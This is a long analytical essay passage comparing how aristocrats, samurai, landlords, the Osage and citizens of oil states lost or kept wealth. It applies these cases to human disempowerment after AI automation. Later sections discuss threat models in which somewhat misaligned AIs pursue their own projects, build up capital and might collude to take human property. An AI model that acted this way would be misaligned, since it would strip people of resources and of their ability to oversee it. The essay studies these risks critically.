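The main confrontation came in 1909, when the chancellor, David Lloyd George, proposed higher taxes on large incomes and estates and a 20% tax on increases in land values. The House of Lords, where nearly all the members were hereditary peers, rejected the budget. After two general elections, the Parliament Act of 1911 took away the Lords' power to block money bills and let them delay most other bills for only about two years. The peers passed the Act themselves, by 131 votes to 114, because the government had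 threatened to have the king create hundreds of new peers. A seat in the Lords was scarce only as long as the Crown kept it scarce. (The land taxes raised very little, and Parliament repealed them in 1920.)

After the First World War, owners sold land on a huge scale. About a million acres in England and Wales came onto the market in 1919 alone, Christopher Klein writes, and by 1921 the *Estates Gazette* estimated that a quarter of England had changed hands, though historians have since questioned that figure. The top rate of death duty had just doubled to 40%, and in August 1921 the Duke of Portland told his tenants that his successors would certainly be unable to live at Welbeck Abbey (Timaru Herald's *England's Gentry* (1921)). But selling was often a good investment. The historian F. M. L. Thompson estimated that land returned about 3% a year in the 1920s and securities 7–8%. An owner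 who sold land for £100,000 and bought securities could therefore increase his annual income from £3,000 to at least £7,000.

Many British peers stayed rich well into the twentieth century. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) uses the official values of peers' estates at death and finds no fall during the farming depression and no serious decline until the Second World War. The values held up between the wars partly because governments had given titles to businessmen, whose larger fortunes hid losses among the older families. The values also leave out land tied up in family settlements, where a fall in farm prices would have shown most clearly. Since the 1980s peers' estates have returned to Victorian levels after inflation, though not relative to the rest of the economy. Their earlier losses were part of a wider decline among rich Britons, as the richest 1%'s share of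 the country's wealth fell from about 70% around 1900 to less than 20% in the early 1980s.

Some families had land that industry made more valuable. The Grosvenors, Dukes of Westminster, owned much of Mayfair and Belgravia in London. Other families collected royalties on coal until the state bought out all the coal owners for about £66 million under a 1938 law. The ninth Duke of Marlborough received $2.5 million in railway stock when he married the American heiress Consuelo Vanderbilt in 1895.

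Aristocrats held on to high office too. The Marquess of Salisbury was prime minister until 1902, a generation after grain prices began to fall. The Earl of Home became prime minister in 1963, but had to give up his title to sit in the House of Commons. Most hereditary peers kept their seats in the Lords until 1999. Millidge is right that Britain's landowners lost their dominance, but it took most of a century, and they used the time to sell land, buy shares and negotiate.

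### How Japan bought out the samurai

The samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors, had much less time. There were about 400,000 samurai households, according to *Taxation and Landownership in the Westernization of Japan* (Ike, 1947). Most had no farmland, because they had lived in castle towns on rice stipends since the seventeenth century. In 1868 a group of mostly lower-ranking samurai overthrew the shogun, the country's military ruler, and formed a government in the emperor's name.

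Samurai reformers in Japan dismantled their own class. They let samurai take up farming and trade in 1872 and created a conscript army in 1873, among other steps listed by Sakeda and Akita in *The Samurai Disestablished*. Conscription removed the original reason for paying the samurai, since commoners could now do the fighting.

The Japanese government reduced the stipends in stages. Nakamura's *National Unification and Land Reform in the Modernization Process of Japan (2)* puts their total value at 34.6 million yen a year in 1869 and 22.7 million in 1871. A new tax then took up to 35% of the largest stipends. In December 1873 the government offered people with small stipends a lump sum to give them up, half in cash and half in certificates (National Archives of Japan's *Sample of Government Certificate for the Stipend (25Yen)*). Nearly 95,000 samurai eventually accepted such an offer, but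 many soon spent the money on living costs.

In 1876 the government made the exchange compulsory and paid only in bonds. The conversion scale in Basco and Tang (2023), in *The Samurai Bond*, implies the following results for hereditary stipends:

| Yearly stipend (yen) | Value of bonds (yen) | Interest rate | Yearly interest (yen) | Share of stipend replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 400,000 | 5% | 20,000 | 25% |
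| 1,500 | 11,250 | 5% | 563 | 38% |
| 550 | 4,813 | 6% | 289 | 53% |
| 60 | 720 | 7% | 50 | 84% |
| 20 | 280 | 7% | 20 | 98% |

The scale favoured the poor, but they had so little that it hardly helped. Nakamura calculates that 84% of recipients got bonds worth 415 yen on average. The interest came to about 8 sen (0.08 yen) a day, when a labourer earned 24 sen. The 519 largest recipients, mostly former lords, got an average of 60,527 yen each and could live comfortably on the interest. Former lords and court nobles also pooled bonds in their own bank, which paid them dividends of 10–12% a year.

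Basco and Tang report that samurai and nobles supplied 76% of the capital of Japan's national banks in 1879, but Nakamura's findings suggest that most samurai did not move successfully from their old asset into this new one. Fewer than a tenth of ordinary samurai became shareholders, and merchants and moneylenders often ran the banks. Inflation after 1877 then reduced what the bonds could buy.

Samurai revolted in 1874, 1876 and 1877 (Ghadimi 2019). Saigō Takamori, a former leader of the new government, led the last and largest revolt, which began in Kagoshima, in the far south-west. Kagoshima's samurai had received most of a special issue of 10% bonds, which replaced their stipends in full. The government's stated reason was that these stipends had been saleable, but Kagoshima also had the strongest private army in the country, which may have helped. The government's army, mostly conscripts,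 defeated the rebels within eight months.

Yamada (2021), in *Making reform and stability compatible with each other*, explains that there was no wider rising because the government found new roles in administration, education, finance and business for samurai who had money or skills, but kept them out of the army. This left the other samurai without the allies who could have organised a serious rebellion. Some samurai agreed with the reform. Sakeda and Akita describe Abei Iwane, who fought local officials for permission to give up his stipend, arguing that anyone who takes unearned income "deprives someone in his country of a day's labor". Abei later became vice-president of the lower house of parliament.

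### What landlords in Japan and Taiwan got for their land

Farm landlords in East Asia lost their position even faster, after the Second World War. They had rented out 48% of Japan's farmland in 1929 and 58% of Taiwan's in 1921, according to *National Unification and Land Reform in the Modernization Process of Japan (1)* (Nakamura, 1985).

In December 1945 Japan's parliament, where landlords had many allies, passed a mild reform that would have let each landlord keep about five hectares of rented land. The American occupation authorities rejected it as inadequate. Under a stricter law of 1946, landlords who lived outside the village had to sell all their rented land there, and those who lived in the village could keep only about one hectare in most of the country. By 1950 the government had bought land from more than two million owners and sold it to their tenants, and the rented share of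 farmland had fallen to about a tenth.

The law fixed the price of land in yen, but wholesale prices rose about sixtyfold between 1945 and 1949. The owner of an average plot of a tenth of a hectare received 760 yen. By 1948 that would buy about thirteen packets of cigarettes, or much less rice than the owner had collected in rent from the plot each year before the war. Former landlords organised and lobbied for years, and in 1965 parliament voted them an extra payment, though by then nobody was proposing to return the land.

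Taiwan's landlords did better because their compensation did not depend on the value of money. In 1949 the government capped rents at 37.5% of the main crop. In 1953 it forced landlords to sell most of their rented land for two and a half times the yearly crop, with 70% of the price in bonds payable in rice or sweet potatoes and 30% in shares of state companies. On a plot yielding 1,000 kilograms of rice a year, the capped rent had been 375 kilograms. The bonds paid about 215 kilograms a year for ten years. The shares were nominally worth another 750 kilograms, but many landlords distrusted them and sold them cheaply. A few families kept or bought more shares and became industrialists, most famously the Koos of Taiwan Cement.

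Neither reform depended on the landlords' consent. The Americans did not need Japanese landlords. Taiwan's rulers had just arrived from mainland China, owned little land on the island, and had already crushed much of the local elite.

### The Osage had an asset that everyone wanted

The Osage, a Native American nation, kept the legal right to their property but could not protect the people who owned it. In the 1870s they bought a reservation in what is now Oklahoma, on rocky land that few white settlers wanted. When Congress divided the surface among the nation's members in 1906, Osage negotiators made sure the nation kept everything underground in common. Each of the 2,229 people on the nation's roll received a headright, an equal share of the income from oil, gas and other minerals.

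The Osage arrangement did very well on three of the four tests of leverage. Oil companies needed the oil, had no substitute for access to the Osage field, and had to deal with one owner. They bid against each other at public auctions, where a single lease could sell for more than $1 million. In 1923 the Osage received over $30 million, or about $13,000 per headright, at a time when many American workers earned less than $1,500 a year.

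White officials and businessmen then got control of much of the money. A 1921 law restricted the payments to many Osage adults until the government judged them competent to manage their own affairs. Local courts appointed guardians, usually white lawyers or businessmen, to approve their spending. David Grann's history *Killers of the Flower Moon* (2017) cites a government estimate that guardians had stolen at least $8 million by 1925.

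Others killed for it, because the law barred outsiders from buying headrights but let them inherit them. Mollie Burkhart's mother and three sisters died between 1918 and 1923, one sister by gunshot and another in an explosion. Their headrights were passing to Burkhart, and if she died, hers would have gone to her white husband, Ernest. His uncle William Hale, a rich cattleman with friends throughout local government, had arranged several of the killings. The official count for the early 1920s was about two dozen murders, and Grann argues the real number was far higher.

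Local doctors, sheriffs and prosecutors did little or helped to hide the crimes, so the Osage council asked the federal government to investigate and paid part of the cost. A court sentenced Hale to life in prison in 1929. In 1925, Congress had barred people who weren't Osage from inheriting headrights from anyone of half or more Osage ancestry. The Osage still own the minerals, which suggests that common ownership and a ban on sales protected the asset. But for several years a valuable headright made its owner less safe, because the people who were supposed to enforce the law wanted the money too.

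### Privileges without duties

Alexis de Tocqueville thought that a class could also provoke its own destruction by keeping its income after it had stopped doing anything in return. In *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856), he argued that the revolt against feudal dues broke out in France, even though the dues were lighter there than in much of Germany, because German lords still governed their districts and French lords no longer did. French lords had once kept order, run the courts and helped the poor, but by the eighteenth century royal officials did most of this. The lords still collected fees from peasants who owned land, though these peasants could see nothing the lords did in return. They also hunted over the peasants' crops and escaped the main direct tax.

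Tocqueville contrasted French nobles, who kept their tax exemptions as a consolation for no longer governing, with English aristocrats, who in his account accepted heavy taxes so that they could keep governing. Tocqueville's theory also fits the samurai, since Abei's complaint about unearned income is nearly the same as the French peasant's. It can't fully explain the French Revolution, which also followed a state bankruptcy and a terrible harvest.

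In 1790 the National Assembly let peasants buy their way out of the dues they owed their lords on the land for 20 to 25 times the yearly amount, as Nakamura describes. Peasants objected to the price, and in 1793 a more radical assembly cancelled the dues without compensation. But nobles who had not fled France could generally keep the land they had managed directly, and many became ordinary landlords.

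### What helped a class survive

The price each group received for giving up its old income is a rough measure of its bargaining power at the time. In Ireland, the British government ended decades of conflict between landlords and tenants by lending tenants money to buy their farms, and under a 1903 law it paid landlords a 12% bonus for selling.

| Group | Who set the terms | Compensation, in years of the income lost |
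|---|---|---|
| Irish landlords, 1903 | A parliament with many landowners in both houses | Usually more than 20, plus the bonus |
| French lords, 1790 | An assembly in which many members collected such dues | 20–25, cancelled in 1793 |
| Samurai, 1876 | Reformers who were mostly samurai themselves | 5–14, after earlier cuts |
| Taiwanese landlords, 1953 | A government that had recently arrived from the mainland | 6.7, at the capped rent |
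| Japanese landlords, 1946–50 | A foreign occupier and a government under its orders | Less than 1, after inflation |

Groups with friends among the people setting the terms mostly got more compensation. The pattern isn't perfect, partly because some governments could afford to pay more than others. In France, a good price also turned out to be worth little once the government that promised it fell. Still, holding office when the terms were set seems to have mattered more than the asset's value, since rice land was essential in Japan and its owners got almost nothing.

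Moving into new assets was the best protection for individual families. British peers with shares and city property, Japanese lords with a bank, and the Koos with their cement company all stayed rich after their class lost its old role. This worked only where the state kept protecting the new assets. It also did little for people who started with small holdings, such as a samurai with 415 yen in bonds, who had too little to both diversify and feed himself.

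Large numbers protected these groups less than one might expect. Samurai and their families made up 5 or 6% of Japan's population, and more than two million landlords had to sell land after 1945, but neither group acted together. Rich and poor samurai were treated very differently, and many of the landlords owned only a little land. The Osage were united but had too few votes to control the county courts. They needed help from Washington, which came after years of killings.

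Slow change gave people time to sell, retrain and find allies. British landowners had about seventy years between the fall in grain prices and their serious loss of wealth. The samurai had nine years between the change of government and the revolt of 1877, and Japan's landlords had about four. But governments can usually move quickly only against people who are already politically weak, so these few cases can't separate the effect of speed from the effect of holding office. The cases also leave out the worst outcomes, such as China's land reform around 1950, in which officials and villagers killed a very large number of landlords.

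### Where the comparison breaks down

All these classes lost to other people. When Japan's landlords gave up their land, millions of tenant families gained it, and when British peers lost their veto, elected politicians gained power. Most people were better off, though the Osage are an exception, since they were a small minority whose neighbours robbed them. If humans as a whole lost wealth and influence to machines, it would be very different from the end of an aristocracy, because there might be no human majority on the winning side. Someone who thinks that AI systems could deserve a share of the future for their own sake might still not regard that as a pure loss.

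The old elites could also find work. Former samurai became teachers, policemen and officials, and younger sons of British peers went into banking and the law. Broad automation would remove that option for nearly everyone, so in this respect the history makes human owners look safer than they would be.

The comparison with aristocrats may also make human owners' position look more dangerous than it would be. Industrialists had their own ambitions and kept what they earned, whereas machines that reliably did what their owners wanted would not build up rival fortunes. People who owned all the machines could therefore keep the gains from every new industry, as if the aristocrats of 1800 had owned the cotton mills and the managers and workers had cared only about making them richer. This reply to Millidge depends on the machines continuing to do what their owners want even when the owners can't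 follow what they are doing. It also leaves open which humans would own the machines, and other humans could still be a threat to those owners, as the Osage's neighbours were when they robbed and killed them.

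## How do citizens fare in states that live on resource income?

The Osage shared an oil income but relied on courts and police that other people ran. Some countries that live on oil run their own courts and police, and they are the closest existing parallel to a whole population of owners whose work the economy hardly needs. Their governments collect the money, so citizens depend on what their rulers pass on. Citizens are comfortable in some of these countries and very poor in others, and most are not democracies.

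### How oil money replaces taxpayers

The economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its present meaning in a 1970 essay on Iran, applying it to countries that regularly receive large rents from abroad. Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, developed this into a theory of politics, which also appeared in a book he edited with Giacomo Luciani. It has four steps:

1. Foreigners pay the rent. An English landlord's income depended on productive tenants, but oil exports can support a country that produces little else.
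2. Few people earn it. In the Arab oil states of the 1980s, only 2–3% of workers produced and distributed the oil wealth, which made up 60–80% of GDP.
3. The government receives it. Oil provided more than 90% of these governments' revenue, so they could manage with almost no taxes. Beblawi thought that untaxed citizens demanded much less say in politics.
4. The government hands some of it out as jobs, land, contracts and free services, which gives the recipients a reason to keep it in power.

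Kuwait's ruler began sharing oil income in the early 1950s by buying land from prominent families at prices that had little to do with market value. Later, foreigners who wanted to practise a trade needed a citizen to lend them his name, and he took a share of their earnings. When the government gave each Kuwaiti the right to buy shares in new companies, people who didn't want the shares sold that right, using their citizenship certificates as proof. After a stock-market crash in 1982, the government compensated "small investors", including people owed as much as $6.75 million.

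The theory still describes the region fairly well. Daoud reports in *A Theory of Everything for the Middle East Political Economy* that taxes in the Gulf states raise less than 5% of GDP, compared with about 25% in advanced economies. Iraq's government employs about 40% of the country's workers and pays them twice as much as private employers do, which Daoud considers a clumsy way to share oil money.

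Several Gulf governments have also invested oil money through state-owned sovereign wealth funds. Daoud argues that this continues the old model, because the income still comes from abroad, takes little domestic work and goes to the government. A state could therefore replace its oil wells with shares in the world's most productive companies without giving its citizens any more control over the money.

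### The "intelligence curse"

In 2025 Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine applied the theory to AI. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they argue that governments would have less reason to look after people once AI had replaced them as workers and taxpayers, and they extend the argument to companies. They call this the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse", the harm that oil and minerals seem to do to many countries.

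Suppose a year of schooling costs the state 100 and raises the taxes a pupil will later pay by 150. The state gains 50, so even a selfish ruler has a reason to build schools. If machines take the jobs and the extra taxes disappear, the state loses 100 on the same year of schooling. Drago and Laine use this reasoning to respond to the hope that people will keep the jobs in which others prefer a human. Parents may well want a human teacher, but a government that lives on taxes from AI companies has little financial reason to pay one.

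Drago and Laine also suggest tracking corporate taxes as a share of government revenue to tell whether the curse is taking hold. In 2022, that share was 11.5% in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's state revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies and their corporate customers provided similar shares, governments would depend much less on people's wages.

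This argument assumes that AI companies earn large profits and that governments can tax them. If competition kept those profits low, governments would instead have to tax the users of AI systems or the owners of scarce inputs such as land and energy.

### Does oil keep countries from becoming democratic?

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) is the best-known early test. Ross used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, scored their governments from 0 to 10 for democracy, and tested whether fuel exports as a share of GDP predicted the score five years later. He adjusted for each country's earlier score, income, Muslim population and OECD membership, and for worldwide changes from year to year. By his estimate, a country as dependent on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria scores about 1.5 points lower than it otherwise would.

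Other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not. That fits the theory, because farming employs many people and its income mostly goes to private owners. The effect was larger in poor countries. Ross's model predicts that in a country of 20 million people, a new oil field exporting $10 billion a year would lower the score by 0.93 if income per person was $800, but by 0.16 if it was $8,000.

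Ross found less support for any single explanation. Governments that relied more on personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, but allowing for this reduced the oil effect by only 17%. Allowing for military spending, which could pay for repression, reduced it by 6%. Ross also quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who doubted the link between taxes and representation in the Middle East. Waterbury argued that heavy taxes there had caused revolts but not demands for democracy.

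Ross reports a more serious problem in a footnote to his article. The oil effect was no longer statistically significant when he controlled for all permanent differences between countries, a method known as fixed effects. Saudi Arabia might have been an absolute monarchy even without oil, so comparing it with Denmark reveals little about oil's effect.

Haber and Menaldo made this their main objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Using data going back to 1800, they compared countries such as Venezuela with their own pasts. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, they found signs of a resource curse in eight, signs of a blessing in 19, and no clear pattern in the other 26. They concluded that resources don't generally make countries less democratic.

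Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. They point out that a country's own past is a poor comparison when the rest of the world is changing. Suppose oil states' democracy scores rise from 20 to 30 while those of otherwise similar countries rise from 20 to 60. Oil would look harmless to researchers who studied only the oil states, but without it those states' scores might have been 30 points higher.

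Andersen and Ross also argue that oil money could not have strengthened most rulers before the 1970s, because foreign companies kept much of it. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that this raised governments' share of oil profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers and five times the rate of countries with at least $500 of oil income per person.

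The average effect is modest, however, and depends on when the change is assumed to have happened. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by one point out of 100 if the change happened in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it happened in 1984. Andersen and Ross think these averages understate the problem, because other studies find that oil helps dictatorships survive but has no average effect on democracies. Lall, who filled gaps in the data statistically, also found evidence of a resource curse after the nationalisations.

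The political scientists Benjamin Smith and David Waldner argued in 2021 that the pattern comes from the particular history of the Middle East and North Africa. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, suggest that researchers may be further from agreement than they were a decade or more earlier.

Brazil offers a cleaner test because a legal formula decides which municipalities receive royalties from offshore oil. The payments depend on geography, population, oil output and world prices, which mayors cannot control. *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026) compared about 950 municipalities and found that the money helped incumbents win re-election, particularly where local institutions were weak. In those places, politicians hired more public employees and spent more on administration and their own campaigns, and more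 people voted. This supports the idea that rulers use windfalls to buy loyalty, although winning re-election as mayor is far short of dictatorship.

Swenson and Schmoll (2026), in *Ballots over Barrels*, warn against blaming oil for problems that existed before it. ExxonMobil discovered huge deposits off Guyana in 2015, and in 2020 the ruling party refused for five months to accept an election defeat. Swenson and Schmoll trace the crisis to ethnic divisions, winner-take-all politics and parties with little commitment to democracy. That seems right for 2020, when oil production had barely begun. But oil revenue helped more than quadruple the national budget between 2020 and 2025, so any effect of government spending on elections may only now be starting.

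### Why some rulers share the money

In Saudi Arabia and Oman, life expectancy is close to 80 and citizens have free public health care and schools. Yet writers on AI sometimes claim that the people of oil states are generally poor. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), for example, says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Drago and Laine are more careful, and discuss both rich and poor oil states.

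The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, a small country in Central Africa. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s. Each then had a single ruler for decades, and each received a little over $8,000 a year per person in resource rents between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to nine in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109. Most people there stayed very poor while the president's circle kept the oil money.

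Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share resource income when they fear revolt. Sultan Qaboos took power in Oman in 1970 during a rebellion in the southern province of Dhofar. He needed to win over the rebels' supporters, so he offered an amnesty and built schools, wells and clinics. Teodoro Obiang, who seized power in Equatorial Guinea in 1979, faced no comparable popular uprising and for years relied on Moroccan soldiers to guard him.

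Suppose a ruler receives 100 a year and has a 60% chance of staying in power if he shares nothing, so he can expect to keep 60. If spending 30 on public services raises his chance to 95%, he can expect to keep 95% of the remaining 70, or 66.5, which makes sharing the better choice. But if he can instead hire a foreign guard for 5 and have a 90% chance of staying in power, he can expect to keep 85.5 while spending nothing on public services. Machines that reliably obeyed him could have the same effect, which is why Drago and Laine don't count on the threat of revolt to protect people.

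The number of citizens matters too. An oil income of $40 billion a year comes to $100,000 each for 400,000 citizens, which is roughly Qatar's position, but only $200 each for 200 million, which is roughly Nigeria's. Even a generous Nigerian government could not support everyone on oil income, so most Nigerians would still have to work.

Gulf citizens have kept their numbers small by excluding most of the people who live and work among them from citizenship. Foreigners hold well over 90% of private-sector jobs in Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, but they can't vote in national elections and very rarely become citizens. Beblawi observed that restrictions on foreigners tightened as oil wealth grew in the 1970s. When citizens live on shared resource income, each new recipient leaves less for the others, so they have a reason to support such rules.

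Citizenship is therefore a valuable asset, but its owners can't always defend it. In May 2024 Kuwait's emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution. The government then took citizenship away from tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had gained it through marriage. They lost their claim to the oil income along with their nationality. On Beblawi's theory, a ruler might feel free to do this because the state's revenue doesn't depend on the people he excludes.

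Venezuela is much closer to the popular picture of the resource curse. It had competitive elections for four decades after 1958, but an economic crisis in the 1990s weakened its democracy, and Hugo Chávez then concentrated power in himself. Pobedonostsev, in *The pitfalls of rent-seeking*, calculates that 10–15% of Venezuela's oil rent reached the state budget under Chávez, compared with 60–70% in Russia. In 2011 the rent was worth 24% of GDP, but the budget received 1.2%. Pobedonostsev explains that leaders of weak states can control oil money through informal funds and use it to reward supporters without public scrutiny.

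After 2013, Venezuela's economy shrank by about three-quarters, and nearly eight million people left the country. Falling oil prices, mismanagement and later American sanctions all contributed. This was worse for citizens than a ruler keeping the rent, because the oil industry that produced the rent also collapsed.

### What Norway and Alaska could rely on

Norway had been a stable democracy for more than 60 years when companies found a large oil field in its waters in 1969. It also had honest officials, independent courts and a critical press. Its government invested much of the oil income in a fund that was worth over $1.7 trillion in early 2025, or more than $300,000 per person. Citizens could vote out a government that wasted the money, and officials could track where it went.

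Norway has never depended on oil as heavily as Kuwait has. According to Ross, fuel exports in 1995 were 13% of GDP in Norway and 46% in Kuwait. Norwegians kept working in other industries and paying high taxes, so their government still depended on them. Norway is good evidence that an established democracy can manage a windfall, but it can't show whether democracy would last if the state no longer needed its people's work.

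Timor-Leste has coped with resource income without starting out rich or having old institutions. It was poor and had a new government when it became independent in 2002, and it soon relied on oil and gas for most of its revenue, but it has held competitive elections and changed governments peacefully. Strong institutions before the windfall probably help, but they don't seem to be necessary.

Alaska comes closest to giving every resident an equal income from oil. Since 1982 the state has paid a yearly dividend from the earnings of its oil fund. In 2016, after a fall in oil prices had left a large budget deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend. Each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. A sitting state senator and two former senators sued, arguing that state law required the full payment.

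The Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the Permanent Fund dividend depends on the legislature setting aside money each year, and that the governor can veto the amount. The state constitution protects the fund's principal but doesn't give residents a right to a payment. Mike Dunleavy was elected governor in 2018 after promising larger dividends, but legislators kept paying less than the old formula required. The 2025 dividend was $1,000.

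Alaska's politicians halved the dividend when they needed money for something else, even though the payment was popular and Alaska is a working democracy. The money still went to public services such as schools, and Alaskans pay no state income tax. An Alaskan with a job could absorb the loss of about $1,000, but someone who lived entirely on such a dividend would have had half as much to live on that year.

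### How an AI-funded state would differ

The Gulf states are the best available model of how citizens would live in an automated economy. Foreign workers do most of the jobs that machines would do, and citizens live partly on income they didn't earn. They are comfortable, which shows that people don't have to be productive to live well. But citizens also lack political power, which fits Drago and Laine's warning, although Gulf rulers already governed without elections before oil.

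Even the richest of these states still need citizens to staff their ministries and police, so rulers have to worry about whether those citizens will obey. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates introduced conscription for male citizens in 2014, and Kuwait brought it back in 2017. If machines could also do administrative and military work, rulers would lose this reason to treat citizens generously, which has survived decades of oil wealth.

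Oil states also depend on foreign economies that run on human labour. Foreign workers and companies earn the money that buys the oil, and foreign engineers and soldiers supply skills that the oil states lack. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition of several hundred thousand soldiers restored Kuwait's government. After broad automation, rulers might not need people in any country for these purposes, and foreign voters and workers would then lose much of their ability to put pressure on those rulers.

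Beblawi distinguished between rent from abroad and domestic rent. He thought a country could sustain a purely domestic rent only if it also had a strong productive sector, and therefore a productive class. That class could resist the rentiers, as Britain's industrialists did. Machines could replace that class without making demands of their own. Most countries have no leading AI company, so they would be more like oil importers, which pay the rent and have to tax something else.

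Oil income also falls from time to time, which can force rulers to seek their people's support. Ross cites research on Jordan, where a drop in foreign aid and money from workers abroad led to stronger demands for representation in the 1980s. Oil producers' democracy scores have tended to rise after their output peaks. AI does not run out like an oil field, so citizens could not count on the government needing their taxes again.

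Many countries that could receive large AI revenues are already democracies, and oil seems to do much less to weaken established democracies than to keep dictatorships in power. Their citizens could set rules for the money before it arrives. But a government that relied on a few AI companies for revenue might give their wishes more weight than its voters', because the companies, unlike an oil field, can move some of their computing abroad.

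## Does owning scarce assets protect human influence or speed its loss?

When landlords, samurai and the citizens of oil states lost out, they mostly lost out to other people. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people as a whole could lose their influence without anyone planning it. People now steer the economy by working and spending. American consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, so firms mostly produce what households want. If wages disappeared, a growing share of spending could come from sources other than households and go to things no household wants.

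The paper calls the milder outcome relative disempowerment. People keep getting richer, perhaps through shares or government payments, but they account for a shrinking part of spending and make fewer of the decisions. Almost all economic activity might eventually go into computing facilities whose calculations are of no use to people. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Suppliers might also stop selling some necessities once human customers became a tiny part of the market.

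Owning a scarce good protects the owner when its price rises. Suppose a household uses 10 units of energy a year and owns a solar farm that produces 10. If AI systems bid the price up from 1 to 100 per unit, the household's energy bill rises from 10 to 1,000, but so does its income from the solar farm, so it can afford as much energy as before. A household that uses the same amount but has no solar farm must find 1,000 a year or go without. The dispute is over whether people would keep owning such assets, and whether owning them would give people any say in decisions.

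### What if AIs own nothing?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson finds the economic part of the argument unconvincing. Davidson accepts that people will stop earning wages, but argues that if AI systems earn no wages and own no property, all income will go to the humans who own the machines. He sees no reason why competition would force people to let AIs own capital, because someone who wants to keep up with rivals can let an AI run everything without oversight and still keep the proceeds.

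Davidson thinks people could stay ahead even if AIs did earn wages. Owners can copy AI workers quickly, so competition could push the AIs' pay down to what it costs to run them. Governments could also tax AI wages at more than 50% and give the money to people.

AIs could earn a large share of total income even if each were paid very little. In the earlier model with fixed land, workers as a group still earned 70% of all income after their numbers had grown a thousandfold. AIs on subsistence pay would have nothing left to save, so they couldn't buy up the economy, which is reassuring for owners. But together they would spend a huge amount on chips and electricity, which could make both unaffordable for people without property.

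Davidson largely agrees that most people would lose economic power, but he expects it to end up with a small number of capital owners, executives and officials. He thinks this is much more likely than all humans losing power. Spreading ownership would help a lot if the danger is a few human owners, but if the danger is that AIs displace all human owners, people also need limits on what AIs can own or decide.

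Davidson also tried to build the best case for the other side and found it more convincing than he expected. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries compete. People come to think it's fine for AIs to pursue their own projects some of the time, and adopt ideologies that excuse it. Those who object use AI less and start fewer companies, so their share of wealth shrinks. The scenario requires AIs that are somewhat misaligned, meaning they pursue aims their users don't share.

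### Can owners keep their property and their share?

Jan Kulveit, who led the gradual disempowerment paper, doubts that human ownership would last. In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026), he points out that a property right is often just a row in a database run by a state or a company. Every owner already depends on the state to enforce such rights, but workers who lose their savings still have their wages, whereas people who live entirely on dividends would lose their only income along with their assets.

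Kulveit also doubts that people could keep their share of the economy by buying a little of everything. He relies on Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), the essay that compares human owners to Europe's aristocrats. The new firms that drive growth in a technological revolution often need little outside money, so their founders keep most of the shares. If existing owners lose 1% of their share to newcomers in each round of investment, they are down to half after 69 rounds, and if they lose 10%, it takes seven. Faster growth also shortens the rounds, so owners lose their share sooner.

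This is a good argument against any particular family staying on top. It extends to humanity as a whole only if the newcomers aren't people. If humans were the only ones who could own companies, every new company would have human owners too. Millidge assumes that independent AIs can build up their own funds, but also writes that there is little direct economic incentive to create them when obedient ones are available.

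Some people favor letting AIs own property. Guive Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, discusses the case for it in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dos Capital* (2026) describes one reason, which is to give AIs a "stake in the legal system". AIs with something to lose might defend the laws that also protect people's property. Mowshowitz expects AIs would instead end up with all the capital. AIs could also agree to take people's property while respecting one another's. Groups that were rich but had little power have often lost their property this way.

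### How quickly could the human share shrink?

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) point out in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that profits kept by AIs reduce people's incomes just as profits paid to foreign investors do. If a country's machines earn 1,000 and either group takes 400, its people have 600 to divide. They expect the human share to vanish gradually in an economy with both human and AI owners, even if the AIs respect human property.

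Compounding is enough to produce this result. Suppose people start with 90% of all wealth and AIs with 10%, and both earn the same return. People consume 3% of their wealth each year, while AIs reinvest everything. The human share falls to half of all wealth in about 73 years. This is the natural logarithm of the starting ratio (9 to 1) divided by the gap in growth rates, or 2.2/0.03. The size of the return doesn't matter because both sides earn it.

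| Share of wealth people start with | Years until half if they consume 1% a year | Years if they consume 3% | Years if they consume 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 220 | 73 | 22 |
| 99% | 460 | 153 | 46 |
| 99.9% | 691 | 230 | 69 |

Cutting the AIs' starting share from 10% to 0.1% only triples the time it takes people's share to fall to half. But this would be the mildest form of relative disempowerment, because people would still be getting much richer. If the return were 10% a year, their wealth would grow nearly 170-fold during the 73 years in which their share fell to half.

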